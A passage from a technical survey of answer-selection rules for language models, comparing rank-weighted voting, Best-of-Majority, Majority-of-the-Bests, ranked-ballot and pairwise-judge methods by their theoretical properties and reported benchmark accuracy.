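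Usman and colleagues point out that no output can have more than $2/N$ of the total weight. With 32 outputs, that is one sixteenth, which protects well against a single output that exploits the scorer. But it also limits how much a good scorer can help. Suppose a nearly perfect verifier puts the only right output first, and the ten outputs that share one wrong answer last. The right output has a weight of 1 and the ten wrong ones total 1.45, so the wrong answer wins. With Kang and colleagues' weights and $p = 2$, the right output would win that comparison by 1,024 to 385. Choosing the exponent therefore means judging how accurate the scorer is, and anyone who uses a fixed schedule makes that judgement without examining the scorer.

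### When extra support loses the vote

Rank weights satisfy score monotonicity in a fixed pool. If an output moves up, it gains at least as much weight as the outputs it overtakes lose in total. This argument doesn't extend to support monotonicity, because adding a new output changes the weights of the old ones.

With Kang and colleagues' weights and $p = 2$, the outputs in a pool of four have weights 16, 9, 4 and 1, in rank order. If the top-ranked output supports answer A and the other three support B, A wins by 16 to 14. If a fifth output is added that also supports A but has the lowest score, the weights become 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. A then has $25 + 1 = 26$ and B has $16 + 9 + 4 = 29$, so B wins.

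The weights in VisConf can fail in the same way. Suppose that in a pool of six outputs, A has ranks 1 and 3 and B has the rest. A wins by 8 to 7 (leaving out the common divisor). Adding a seventh output, for A, at the bottom gives that output a weight of 0 but raises the weight of every other output by 1. This adds 4 to B's total and 2 to A's, so B wins by 11 to 10.

A loses whichever answer the fifth output supports, so its loss cannot be a response to poor support for A. If the fifth output supports a new answer, C, the result between A and B is 25 to 29, and if it supports B, the result is 25 to 30. The loss therefore can't be defended as a fair reading of weak evidence, even though an answer that attracts poor arguments may deserve less trust and the optimal weights also let a poor output count against its own answer. The ranks also don't show that the new output is poor, because it comes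 last whether it is worthless or only slightly worse than the other four.

A better defence concerns B's outputs. If the scores have no absolute meaning, the only way to judge an output is to compare it with other outputs from the same model. The analysis of reward hacking by Khalaf and colleagues used an output's percentile among everything the model could write. For N random draws, the expected percentile of the output at rank $r$ is

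$$\frac{N-r+1}{N+1},$$

so the weights of Kang and colleagues are proportional to this estimate raised to the power $p$. With four outputs, the estimate for B's worst output is the 20th percentile. After the fifth output arrives below it, the estimate is the 33rd. B's three outputs had looked like some of the worst the model could produce, and the new output is evidence that they are closer to average. A's top output has less room to improve, and its estimate rises only from the 80th percentile to the 83rd.

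On this reading, the reversal is a reasonable correction to a rough estimate. It should also become rare as the pool grows, because one more random output hardly changes the percentiles of a large pool. The violation of support monotonicity is then a small-sample effect that a system can probably tolerate if it draws every output at random from one model.

The defence fails if the added outputs are not random draws. Someone who wants B to win can submit worthless outputs, even ones that support A, and each of them makes B's outputs look better. A wins 16 to 14 in the original pool, but adding ten worthless outputs with ten different answers would make B win 434 to 196. With enough of them, the weights of the original outputs become almost equal, and the comparison between A and B becomes a majority vote. Min-max normalisation is even more vulnerable to this, since one very low score is enough.

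Designers can prevent this in two ways. The first is to estimate percentiles from a separate batch of outputs that nobody can add to. Each output then has a fixed weight of zero or more, so extra support cannot hurt an answer. The second is to make the weight depend only on the position from the top, for example $1/r$, regardless of pool size. A new output at rank $r$ then adds $1/r$ to its answer, and the outputs it pushes down lose less than $1/r$ in total, so its answer's total cannot fall and no other total can rise. But with these weights, the top output in a pool of 32 has a quarter of the total weight, compared with one sixteenth in VisConf, so an output that the scorer wrongly ranks first has four times as much influence.

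## Frequency filters combined with a reward model

Reward-weighted and rank-weighted voting combine agreement and quality in a single total. Two newer rules apply agreement and quality in separate steps. Best-of-Majority discards rare answers, then picks the highest-scoring answer from the rest. Majority-of-the-Bests runs best-of-N many times on subsets of the candidate pool and returns the answer that wins most often.

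### Best-of-Majority

Di and colleagues designed Best-of-Majority for systems that may submit up to $k$ answers and are judged by the best of them, such as a coding assistant that can try several programs. With $k = 1$ it returns a single answer, like the other rules. It has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ outputs and group them by final answer.
2. Calculate each answer's share of the pool.
3. Discard every answer whose share is below a threshold $\alpha$.
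4. Return the $k$ remaining answers with the highest scores, or all of them if no more than $k$ remain.

The filter is used because a reward model is trained on few examples of answers the generator rarely writes, so its scores for those answers are less reliable. The reward model's root-mean-square error over the generator's outputs is $\epsilon$. If the generator produces an answer with probability $p$ and the reward model's score for it is off by $e$, that answer alone contributes $pe^2$ to $\epsilon^2$, so $e$ can be at most $\epsilon/\sqrt{p}$.

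With an $\epsilon$ of 0.03, the scorer can overrate an answer that makes up 5% of the outputs by at most 0.13, but one that makes up 0.1% by as much as 0.95. A pool of $N$ samples typically includes answers with probabilities as low as about $1/N$, so the largest possible error under best-of-N grows in proportion to $\epsilon\sqrt{N}$. A filter keeps this error near $\epsilon/\sqrt{\alpha}$ however large the pool becomes.

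### The regret theorems

Di and colleagues compare the rules by their regret, the expected gap in true quality between the best possible answer and the best of the $k$ submitted. They assume that quality lies between 0 and 1 and that exactly one answer, $y^*$, has quality 1. If the model gives that answer with probability $\pi(y^*)$, the coverage from the section on best-of-N is

$$C^* = \frac{1}{\pi(y^*)},$$

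which is the average number of samples needed to see the best answer once. A best answer with a probability of 5% has a $C^*$ of 20. The scorer's error on $y^*$ itself is $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$, which is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{C^*}$ by the argument above.

The table gives the worst-case regret, leaving out constants and logarithms. The lower bounds require $y^*$ to be rare enough relative to $k$, and the best-of-N bound applies when $N$ is at least $C^*$.

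| Rule | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Majority voting, with or without score weights | At least a constant, even with a perfect scorer |
| Best-of-N | At least $\min\{1,\ \epsilon\sqrt{N/k}\}$ |
| Best-of-Majority with $\alpha = 3/(4C^*)$ and enough samples | At most $\epsilon_{\text{opt}} + \epsilon\sqrt{C^*/k}$ |
| Any rule | At least $\epsilon_{\text{opt}} + \epsilon\sqrt{C^*/k}$ |

Majority voting can fail even if the system submits several answers. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 5%, three answers of quality 0.5 have 10% each, and a worthless answer has the other 65%. If the system submits the three most frequent answers, the best of them is 0.5 worse than the best answer available, and drawing more samples makes this result more certain.

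Best-of-N can fail when the scorer overrates several rare answers. In a large enough pool, at least $k$ of them appear and take all $k$ places. Best-of-N can also fail if $N$ is below $C^*$, because the pool may not contain the best answer.

The last row comes from a case where $2k$ answers are equally common and have equal scores, but one is truly better than the others. Whichever $k$ answers a rule submits, it misses the best one in half of the possible cases. The guarantee for Best-of-Majority matches this limit up to constants, so no rule can have a substantially better worst case.

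### Why the filter bounds the damage

The proof for Best-of-Majority is short once the pool is large enough to estimate frequencies well. With $\alpha = 3/(4C^*)$, the best answer $y^*$ then passes the filter, and every answer less than a quarter as common fails. If the system submits $y^*$, the regret is zero. If it doesn't, each of the $k$ submitted answers must score at least as high as $y^*$. A submitted answer can therefore be worse than $y^*$ by at most the amount $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ that the scorer underrates $y^*$, plus the amount that it overrates the submitted answer.

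Every submitted answer has a probability of at least $1/(4C^*)$, so the squared errors of all $k$ add up to at most $4C^*\epsilon^2$. The smallest of the $k$ errors cannot exceed their root mean square, which gives

$$\text{regret} \ \le\ \epsilon_{\text{opt}} + 2\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{k}} + 5C^*e^{-N/(32C^*)}.$$

The last term bounds the chance that the sampled frequencies are misleading. If $\epsilon$ is 0.03 and $C^*$ is 20, the middle term is 0.27 for one answer and 0.13 for four.

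Because of the last term, the guarantee requires many samples in practice. A threshold of 0.005, which Di and colleagues used in many of their experiments, corresponds to a $C^*$ of 150. With 500 samples, the last term is far above 1, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing the term to 1% takes about 54,000 samples. The actual risk is smaller than the bound but still considerable. An answer with a probability of 1 in 150 appears the required three times in 500 samples only 65% of the time.

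For a single answer, best-of-N has nearly the same guarantee as Best-of-Majority if $N$ is chosen well. Huang and colleagues prove that when the best answer is unique, the regret of best-of-N is at most about $e^{-N/C^*} + \epsilon\sqrt{N}$. Setting $N$ slightly above $C^*$ makes this roughly $\epsilon\sqrt{C^*}$. The advantage of Best-of-Majority is that drawing too many samples does not reduce quality.

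### Scaling monotonicity with an unknown $C^*$

Best-of-Majority is scaling-monotonic as the first section defined the term, because every part of its bound approaches zero as $\epsilon$ falls and $N$ grows. But the definition holds $C^*$ fixed, and the proof uses $C^*$ to set $\alpha$. In practice, a designer doesn't know how often the model will give the best answer to a new question, and so uses one $\alpha$ for many questions. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.015 and the model gives the right answer 1% of the time. With a large pool, the filter almost certainly removes the right answer, even if the scorer is perfect. With a fixed threshold, Best-of-Majority is therefore scaling-monotonic only on questions whose best answer has a probability above $\alpha$. This requirement is still much weaker than majority voting's, which is that the right answer be the most common one.

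### Accuracy at different thresholds

Di and colleagues tested the rule with outputs from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and scores from AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained on mathematics. They grouped mathematically equivalent answers and gave each group the average score of its outputs. Their version of best-of-N also ranks answers by average score, so it is the same as Best-of-Majority with $\alpha = 0$. It can differ from plain best-of-N, which returns the single highest-scoring output. The table shows their results with 500 samples per problem.

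| Rule | Copies needed to pass | MATH-500, one answer | MATH-500, ten answers | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1 | 83.6% | 90.0% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Best-of-Majority, $\alpha = 0.003$ | 2 | 86.0% | 90.0% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| Best-of-Majority, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 3 | 86.8% | 90.2% | 53.3% | 70.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, $\alpha = 0.015$ | 8 | 87.4% | 89.8% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
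| Majority voting | – | 86.4% | 90.0% | 36.7% | 60.0% |

With one answer on MATH-500, the rule at its best threshold beats best-of-N by 3.8 points but majority voting by only 1.0, or five problems out of 500. Even that lead is slightly overstated, because Di and colleagues compared the thresholds on the test problems, and at the lowest threshold the rule did worse than majority voting. With ten answers, all the rules are within 0.4 points of each other, because each usually includes a right answer among its ten if the pool contains one.

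The threshold that worked best on MATH-500 was among the worst on AIME, where right answers are rarer. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and most of the differences with one answer are too small to interpret. The results with ten answers are more informative. Removing other answers can only move a surviving right answer up the ranking, so if a filter loses a problem that best-of-N solved, it must have discarded the right answer. With $\alpha = 0.015$ the number of problems solved fell from 22 to 18, so the filter discarded the right answer on at least four problems.

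Di and colleagues also varied the number of samples on AIME from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-N tended to get worse as the number grew, whereas Best-of-Majority stayed roughly level from 200 samples on, as the theorems predict. They reached the same overall conclusion with a second reward model, InternLM2-reward, which is not specialised in mathematics.

### Majority-of-the-Bests

In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that best-of-N can give different answers on two runs of the same question. They tested it on 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, using outputs from the small open model Qwen2.5-3B and scores from the reward model ArmoRM. With 64 samples, best-of-N had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being right on about 175 of the questions. On one question, a single sample was right 30% of the time, and best-of-N was right less than 80% of the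 time even with large pools. If best-of-N picks the right answer more often than any other on such a question, a system with access to the probabilities could return that answer every time.

One way to estimate the most likely winner is to split the pool into batches, run best-of-N on each and take a vote. This uses each output only once, so a pool of 128 yields 11 batches of 11. Majority-of-the-Bests reuses the outputs without generating new ones, through bootstrapping, a standard statistical method that treats a sample as a stand-in for the population it came from. The system draws $m$ outputs from the pool at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and records the answer of the highest-scoring one. It repeats this many times, for example 10,000, and returns the answer recorded most often.

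The repetition is unnecessary, because the probabilities have an exact formula. The output at rank $r$ wins a resample if none of the $m$ draws ranks above it and at least one draw picks it. Without ties, this has probability

$$\left(\frac{N-r+1}{N}\right)^m - \left(\frac{N-r}{N}\right)^m.$$

Adding these probabilities for all outputs with the same answer gives that answer's chance of winning. Scorio, an open-source library of selection rules, computes it this way.

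The formula shows that Majority-of-the-Bests is a form of rank-weighted voting. In a large pool, its weights are nearly proportional to $(N-r+1)^{m-1}$, the schedule of Kang and colleagues from the previous section with $p = m-1$. The method is majority voting at $m = 1$ and approaches best-of-N as $m$ grows. With 128 outputs and $m = 11$, $p$ is about 10, far above the 1.2 that Kang and colleagues suggest for pools of this size. The top output then has 8.3% of the total weight instead of 1.7%. Steeper weights make sense if a trained reward model is more informative than the generator's own confidence, which Kang and colleagues used.

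### Choosing the size of the resamples

The scores have little effect on the result when $m$ is small, but a few outputs can determine it when $m$ is large. If $m$ equals $N$, as in ordinary bootstrapping, the top-scoring output appears in at least 63% of the resamples and wins each one it appears in, so the rule always returns the same answer as best-of-N.

Rakhsha and colleagues propose two ways to set $m$. The simpler one rounds $\sqrt{N}$ down to a whole number. The adaptive one calculates the distribution of winners for a series of sizes, each 75% of the one before, and chooses the size whose distribution differs least from that of its neighbour. In their tests, both came close to the accuracy of the best fixed schedule, so the choice between them seems to matter little.

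They also prove that the bootstrap is consistent. If there are finitely many possible answers and the score distributions behave regularly near their upper ends, the estimated distribution of winners approaches the true distribution for best-of-$m$ as $N$ grows. This requires $m$ to grow too, but more slowly than $N$, as $m = \sqrt{N}$ does.

The theorem guarantees a good estimate of what best-of-$m$ would return, which is not necessarily the right answer. A companion theorem gives the limiting accuracy of best-of-N. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the right answer, and suppose that right outputs are $c$ times as likely as wrong ones to exceed a very high score. As $N$ grows, the probability that best-of-N is right approaches

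$$\frac{cp}{1-p+cp}.$$

On a true-or-false question with a $p$ of 30%, best-of-N is right 56% of the time in the limit if $c$ is 3, and 46% of the time if $c$ is 2. Majority-of-the-Bests is almost always right in the first case and almost always wrong in the second. Majority-of-the-Bests has a ceiling like the one Bay and Yearick describe for majority voting, except that the right answer must be the most likely winner of best-of-N instead of the most likely answer.

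### Gains over best-of-N and over weighted voting

Rakhsha and colleagues tested three generators with 3 to 9 billion parameters, two reward models (ArmoRM and GRM) and five benchmarks, in 30 combinations. They report consistent improvements over best-of-N in 25 of them. With 128 samples and the adaptive $m$, their detailed results contain 23 gains, two exact ties and five losses of at most 0.9 points. The rule beat best-of-N by 1.1 to 11.4 points in all 18 combinations on MATH-500 and on the mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU-Pro. The ties and losses were all on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

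To find the source of the gains, they tested the rule's two changes to best-of-N separately, using one generator and one reward model. Choosing from $m$ outputs instead of $N$ hurt most on questions where the generator was rarely right but the reward model was accurate, since a small resample often misses a rare right answer. Taking the most frequent winner helped most where the generator and reward model were both good enough to make the right answer the most likely winner. The overall gain was largest on questions where this was true but best-of-N was still unreliable.

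Majority-of-the-Bests outperforms reward-weighted voting less consistently. In further tests with Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent reward model, weighted voting scored higher than adaptive Majority-of-the-Bests in five of 15 combinations. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro with Llama-3.1-8B, weighted voting reached 69.5% and Majority-of-the-Bests 66.0%. The case for using ranks is stronger when the scale of the scores is unknown. On CommonsenseQA with the same generator and GRM as the scorer, weighted voting reached only 36%, while majority voting reached 76% and Majority-of-the-Bests 78%. Negative scores would explain this gap, for the reason given in the previous section.

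### Rescaled scores and extra support

Majority-of-the-Bests uses only the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves its result the same. Best-of-Majority with averaged scores gives the same result when all scores are multiplied by a positive number, since every group's average changes in the same way. For the same reason, and unlike reward-weighted voting, it is unaffected by adding a constant to all scores. Other order-preserving changes can still affect it.

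This version of Best-of-Majority violates support monotonicity, as does any rule that picks the highest average. If A has two outputs that score 0.9, B has one that scores 0.8, and both answers pass the filter, adding a third output for A that scores 0.3 lowers A's average to 0.7, and B wins. Raising all these scores to the fourth power preserves their order, but A then wins again, with an average of 0.44 to B's 0.41.

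Scorio also lets the user replace each group's average score with its sum or its highest score. Using the highest score restores support monotonicity, because another output for the winner cannot lower the winner's highest score or its share of the pool, and can only reduce the shares of other answers. But this version loses scaling monotonicity. Suppose a wrong answer makes up half of the pool, and the scorer mistakenly gives the maximum score to one in 1,000 of the outputs with that answer. These mistakes hardly affect the group's average, but in a large enough pool they raise its highest score to the maximum.

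The theorems assume one score per answer, so they don't apply directly to this choice. But their argument also applies to average scores, because the squared error of a group's average score is never larger than the average squared error of its outputs' scores.

Majority-of-the-Bests violates support monotonicity even when $m$ is fixed. Suppose $m = 3$ and the pool has four outputs, with A at rank 1 and B at ranks 2 to 4. A has a probability of 37/64 and B has 27/64, so A wins. Adding a fifth output for A at the bottom rank changes the probabilities to 62/125 for A and 63/125 for B, so B wins. The cause is the same as for the rank weights in the previous section.

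Setting $m$ to $\sqrt{N}$, rounded down, creates a second way for extra support to hurt. Suppose B has the top two outputs in a pool of eight and A has the other six. Here $m$ is 2, and A wins by 36/64 to 28/64. Adding a ninth output that supports A but ranks last raises $m$ to 3. This gives the top ranks more weight, and B wins by 386/729 to 343/729. If $m$ had stayed at 2, A would have won easily. Fixing $m$ in advance prevents this reversal but not the first kind.

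### Copies and rare answers

Both rules violate independence of clones on the six-output pool from the first section. A's three outputs scored 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, B's two scored 0.7 and 0.6, and C's one scored 0.9. With an $\alpha$ of 0.3, Best-of-Majority discards C and returns B, and Majority-of-the-Bests with an $m$ of 2 also returns B. Adding exact copies of C's output changes the answer that each rule returns.

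| Copies of C's output added | Best-of-Majority | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | B |
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | C | C |

Adding one copy makes Best-of-Majority return A, the answer with the lowest scores. The pool grows to seven, so B's share falls from 33% to 29%, below the threshold. C's share is also 29%, so only A passes. Any threshold based on shares has this weakness. In a pool of 500 with an $\alpha$ of 0.005, adding 101 outputs with other answers is enough to eliminate an answer given by three outputs.

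An overrated answer also needs only three copies to pass the filter in such a pool. The filter is therefore weak if one of several agents can submit outputs on purpose, but it works well against accidents of sampling. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is worthless but overrated, as in the example from the section on best-of-N, and that all these outputs give the same answer. That answer appears in 39% of pools of 500, and best-of-N returns it every time it appears. It appears three or more times, and so passes the filter, in only 1.4% of pools.

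Majority-of-the-Bests also usually avoids this answer at ordinary pool sizes. With 500 outputs, $m$ is 22, and a single top-scoring output wins only 4% of the resamples. But $m$ grows with the pool. It reaches 693 at about 480,000 outputs, and from then on more than half of the resamples are expected to contain the worthless answer. Majority-of-the-Bests with this schedule therefore fails scaling monotonicity, although it deteriorates far more slowly than best-of-N, which returns the worthless answer more than half of the time once the pool reaches 693 outputs.

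This protection also makes rare right answers less likely to win. Suppose the scorer is perfect and all the wrong outputs give the same answer. In a pool of 500, the right answer needs three copies to win under Best-of-Majority with an $\alpha$ of 0.005, but 16 under Majority-of-the-Bests with an $m$ of 22. Keeping $m$ fixed as the pool grows would prevent the eventual failure if $m$ is large enough for most resamples to contain the right answer. The designer would then have to choose $m$ based on $C^*$, the same unknown quantity that determines $\alpha$.

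## Rankings and head-to-head comparisons

The rules in the previous sections take a single answer from each output. A model can also rank several answers at the end of a response, which gives the system the model's second and third choices. The system can then use rules designed for elections and compare any two answers head to head. A judge model that reads two outputs and picks the better one makes such comparisons directly.

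### Ballots that rank several answers

Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, prompted models to finish each response with a ranking such as C > B > A > D. For multiple-choice questions the ranking covers all the options. For open-ended questions the model proposes four or five answers of its own. The system collects eight rankings and combines them with one of three rules:

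- Instant runoff counts first choices. If no answer has more than half, the rule removes the answer with the fewest, transfers those ballots to their next choices, and counts again.
- The Borda count, with $m$ answers on each ballot, gives $m$ points for first place, $m-1$ for second, and so on.
- Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, then averages over the ballots.

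The rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. The paper explains instant runoff with an example in which three ballots rank a > b > c, two rank b > c > a, and three rank c > a > b. Under majority voting, a and c tie. Instant runoff removes b, whose two ballots go to c, and c wins by 5 to 3. The Borda count picks a, with 17 points to 16 for c and 15 for b, and mean reciprocal rank also picks a.

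Wang, Wang and Huang tested ten models on six benchmarks covering common sense, school science, algebra, factual completion, dates and unscrambling words. On average across the benchmarks, the best of the three rules beat majority voting by 1.5 to 5.0 percentage points on eight open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The margin was 5.3 points on GPT-3.5 but only 0.5 on GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model, where it scored 87.4% against 86.9% for majority voting. The three rules were always within 1.2 points of each other, so using rankings at all mattered more than the choice of rule.

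Some of the gain may come from the prompt. With only one answer on each ballot, all three rules reduce to majority voting, yet they still did better than the ordinary majority vote on the factual completion task. On the common sense task, they needed at least two answers per ballot to do better. Rankings also reduce ties, which are frequent with eight votes. Majority voting tied on 5.1% of the common sense questions, and mean reciprocal rank tied on 2.3%. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and the small gain on GPT-4-Turbo gives little reason to expect a large gain from current models.

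### A winner that loses every head-to-head contest

Hua and colleagues use two sets of seven ballots to show what first choices leave out.

| Set | Three ballots | Two ballots | Other two ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A > B > C | B > C > A | C > B > A |
| Second | A > B > C | B > A > C | C > A > B |

Majority voting returns A in both sets, with three first choices to two each for B and C. In the first set, however, A loses head-to-head to both B and C, by 4 to 3 each time. B also beats C by 5 to 2, so B is the Condorcet winner. In the second set, A beats each rival by 5 to 2 and is the Condorcet winner. The first choices are identical in the two sets, so no rule that counts only first choices can return the Condorcet winner in both.

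Instant runoff can also miss it. In the first set, B and C tie for the fewest first choices. If the tie-break removes B, its ballots go to C, and C beats A by 4 to 3.

Condorcet's jury theorem gives a reason to prefer the head-to-head winner when one answer is right. If each response is independently more likely than not to rank the right answer above any given wrong answer, then with enough responses the right answer will almost certainly beat every rival, even if it is rarely ranked first. Rankings can therefore get past the modal ceiling on questions where the model usually puts the right answer second. But they can also make results worse. If a model puts the right answer first 40% of the time and last the rest of the time, the right answer may get the most first choices but will lose every head-to-head contest.

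### Building comparisons from confidence

Ordinary samples contain no second choices. Hua and colleagues replace them with comparisons of confidence in a method called Pairwise-Guided Logit Adjustment (October 2026). For two answers $u$ and $v$, the system compares every output that gives $u$ with every output that gives $v$, and records the share of pairs in which $u$'s output has the higher score minus the share in which it has the lower one:

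$$Y_{uv} = \frac{1}{|G(u)|\,|G(v)|}\sum_{i \in G(u)}\ \sum_{j \in G(v)} \operatorname{sgn}(s_i - s_j).$$

These numbers form a comparison matrix. The advantage of $u$, written $A_u$, is its average result against its rivals, with each rival weighted by its number of votes. The system returns the answer with the highest value of

$$|G(u)|\; e^{A_u}.$$

The exponential comes from choosing the distribution over answers that maximises average advantage minus a penalty equal to its KL divergence from the original vote shares. The solution multiplies each vote share by $e^{A_u}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

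An advantage always lies between −1 and 1, so no answer can overtake a rival that has more than $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as many votes. An answer given by only one output, even if that output outranks all the others, can beat a rival with seven votes but not one with eight. This limits both the damage from one overrated output and the benefit of a good scorer that finds one right output among many wrong ones.

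With plain vote counts, the method uses only the order of the scores, like the rank weights from a single scorer. It therefore satisfies every version of scale invariance. It also satisfies score monotonicity, because raising an output's score can only improve its answer's comparisons. Hua and colleagues prove that $A_u$ depends only on the number of outputs that give $u$ and their average rank.

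The comparison matrix does not always contain a Condorcet winner, even though one scorer ranks the whole pool. Suppose nine outputs are numbered 1 to 9 in order of rising confidence, and answer A has outputs 2, 4 and 9, answer B has 1, 6 and 8, and answer C has 3, 5 and 7. A's output has higher confidence than B's in five of the nine pairs, B's has higher confidence than C's in five, and C's has higher confidence than A's in five. The three answers form a cycle, and the method ties them.

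### Results and variants

The adjustment raised accuracy by an average of about 2 percentage points across 33 combinations of model and benchmark. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the 30 AIME problems from the first section, it raised the accuracy of majority voting from 69.5% to 75.0%, a gain of between one and two problems.

Simpler rank weights achieve much of the gain. On four combinations of Qwen3 models and mathematics competitions, majority voting averaged 57.0%, a plain sum of ranks 59.0%, and the adjustment 60.5%. The methods that used confidence all used the same measure of it. By contrast, Althoubi's comparison showed no significant gain from confidence.

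Hua and colleagues also tested how much the method depends on the scorer. They shuffled a process reward model's scores among the outputs for the head-to-head comparisons but left the votes unchanged. With the original scores, a right output outranked a wrong one 73% of the time, and the adjustment raised accuracy by 2.2 points. With fully shuffled scores, the adjustment lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points, because the votes still counted.

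Two variants are based on older election rules. Copeland's rule scores an answer by the number of rivals it beats minus the number it loses to, regardless of the margins. Maximin scores an answer only by its worst head-to-head result. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks when the adjustment starts from plain votes.

| Rule | InternLM2-Math-Plus-1.8B | InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B | DeepSeek-Math-RL-7B |
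|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting alone | 17.90% | 29.42% | 33.11% |
| Rivals weighted by votes | 20.47% | 33.08% | 33.80% |
| Copeland | 20.68% | 32.52% | 33.78% |
| Maximin | 19.03% | 31.17% | 33.25% |

Maximin was consistently the weakest variant, probably because one stray output can determine every answer's worst result. If a wrong answer has a single output with the highest confidence in the pool, every other answer loses to it completely and scores −1, so the comparisons among those other answers have no effect. The default rule gives little weight to a rival with one vote.

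### Extra support that hurts

Pairwise-Guided Logit Adjustment violates support monotonicity. In the four-output pool from the rank-weights example, one output for A outranks three for B. A has one vote and an advantage of 1, so its score is $e$, or 2.72. B has three votes and an advantage of −1, so its score is $3/e$, or 1.10, and A wins. If the pool gains a second output for A that ranks below all the others, A's outputs win three of the six comparisons and lose three. Both advantages are then zero, and B wins by 3 to 2.

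As with rank weights, a new output can change the result without supporting either answer. If the fifth output gives a third answer, C, and ranks last, A's score stays at 2.72. But B now loses to one rival and beats another by the same number of votes, so its advantage rises to zero and it wins with a score of 3. If the fifth output supports B instead, A still wins, by 2.72 to 1.47. Someone who wants B to win therefore gains more by submitting worthless outputs for other answers than for B.

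### Judges that compare two outputs

A judge that only picks the better of two outputs needs no numerical scale, so an arbitrary zero or unit cannot affect the result. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses such judges in a knockout tournament. The system samples eight outputs and pairs them off, and the winner of each match advances until one output remains. Five copies of one language model judge each match, each with instructions to compare the outputs on a different aspect or in a different way, such as looking for calculation errors or checking edge cases. A judge may express no preference.

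Language-model judges often favour an output because of its position in the prompt. When GPT-5-mini judged solutions by GPT-5.2, it preferred the first one only about a third of the time. Each judge in the tournament therefore compares the two outputs in both orders, with a random choice if its two verdicts conflict. Seven matches with five judges and two orders take 70 calls.

The tournament had the best result in 14 of the 15 combinations of three generators and five benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy of each rule when GPT-5.2 wrote the outputs. HMMT is a mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of hard academic questions, and the answer in the chess task is a legal destination square for a piece.

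| Rule | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| Best-of-N with a reward model | 68.0% | 30.1% | 11.7% | 58.3% |
| Most approvals from the five judges | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
| Tournament, five general verdicts per match | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
| Tournament, five aspects per match | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |

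Under the approval rule, the same five judges accept or reject each output separately. This rule beat the tournament with general verdicts on all four tasks, so head-to-head comparison alone does not explain the full method's success. Much of that success comes from judging separate aspects, perhaps because five answers to one general question tend to share the same error.

### Cycles and brackets

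A knockout tournament works best if preferences are transitive, so that a judge who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on responses from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences broke transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences broke it on 21% to 23% in every case, near the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Position bias caused only part of the problem.

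Newer judges still have some intransitive preferences. Guan and Du found that individual judges' preferences were transitive for 89% to 98% of triples, depending on the aspect judged and the model. A pool of eight outputs contains 56 triples, so even the most consistent judge would break transitivity about once per pool. A panel can produce a cycle even when every member is consistent. If three judges rank X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one.

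When the three best outputs form such a cycle, the bracket decides the winner. With a fourth output, W, that loses to all three, whichever output meets W in the first round wins the tournament. If X meets W, Y beats Z in the other match and then loses to X in the final. If Y meets W, Z beats X and then loses to Y. If Z meets W, X beats Y and then loses to Z.

Replacing W with a clone of X also changes the odds. The clone, X′, is slightly worse than X but also beats Y and loses to Z. If X meets X′ in the first round, X wins the tournament. Z wins in the other two possible brackets. With a random bracket, the clone raises Z's chance of winning from one third to two thirds and reduces Y's to zero.

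Guan and Du conclude that the bracket rarely matters in practice. Over five random brackets per problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied from 80.7% to 84.0% on AIME and from 36.6% to 40.9% on HMMT. But the lowest HMMT accuracy equals the approval rule's, so the tournament's lead there could come from a favorable bracket. Total accuracy can also understate the bracket's effect, because two brackets can produce the same number of correct answers on different problems.

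Guan and Du ran a more informative test on the chess task. They held all 28 possible matches for each pool and returned the output with the most wins, which is Copeland's rule. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 75.7%, or 17 more problems out of 300. The ceiling was 80.0%, the share of pools that contained a right output. Errors in single matches probably explain more of this gain than cycles do. The panel preferred the right output in 87.9% of matches between a right and a wrong one. If its errors were independent, a lone right output would survive three knockout rounds only 68% of the time, whereas under Copeland's rule it could lose a match and still win.

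The extra accuracy requires four times as many matches, and Copeland's rule still violates independence of clones. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, each output has one win and one loss. Adding an exact copy of Y that draws with the original gives X a second win, so X wins outright.

### Ranking rules that resist clones

With a panel of judges, the judges are the voters and the outputs are the candidates, so a duplicate output adds a candidate without adding a vote. Independence of clones then keeps its original meaning from elections. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with 12 ballots on four candidates, two of which, A1 and A2, are clones.

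| Number of ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A1 > A2 > B > C |
| 2 | A2 > A1 > B > C |
| 4 | B > C > A2 > A1 |
| 3 | C > A2 > A1 > B |

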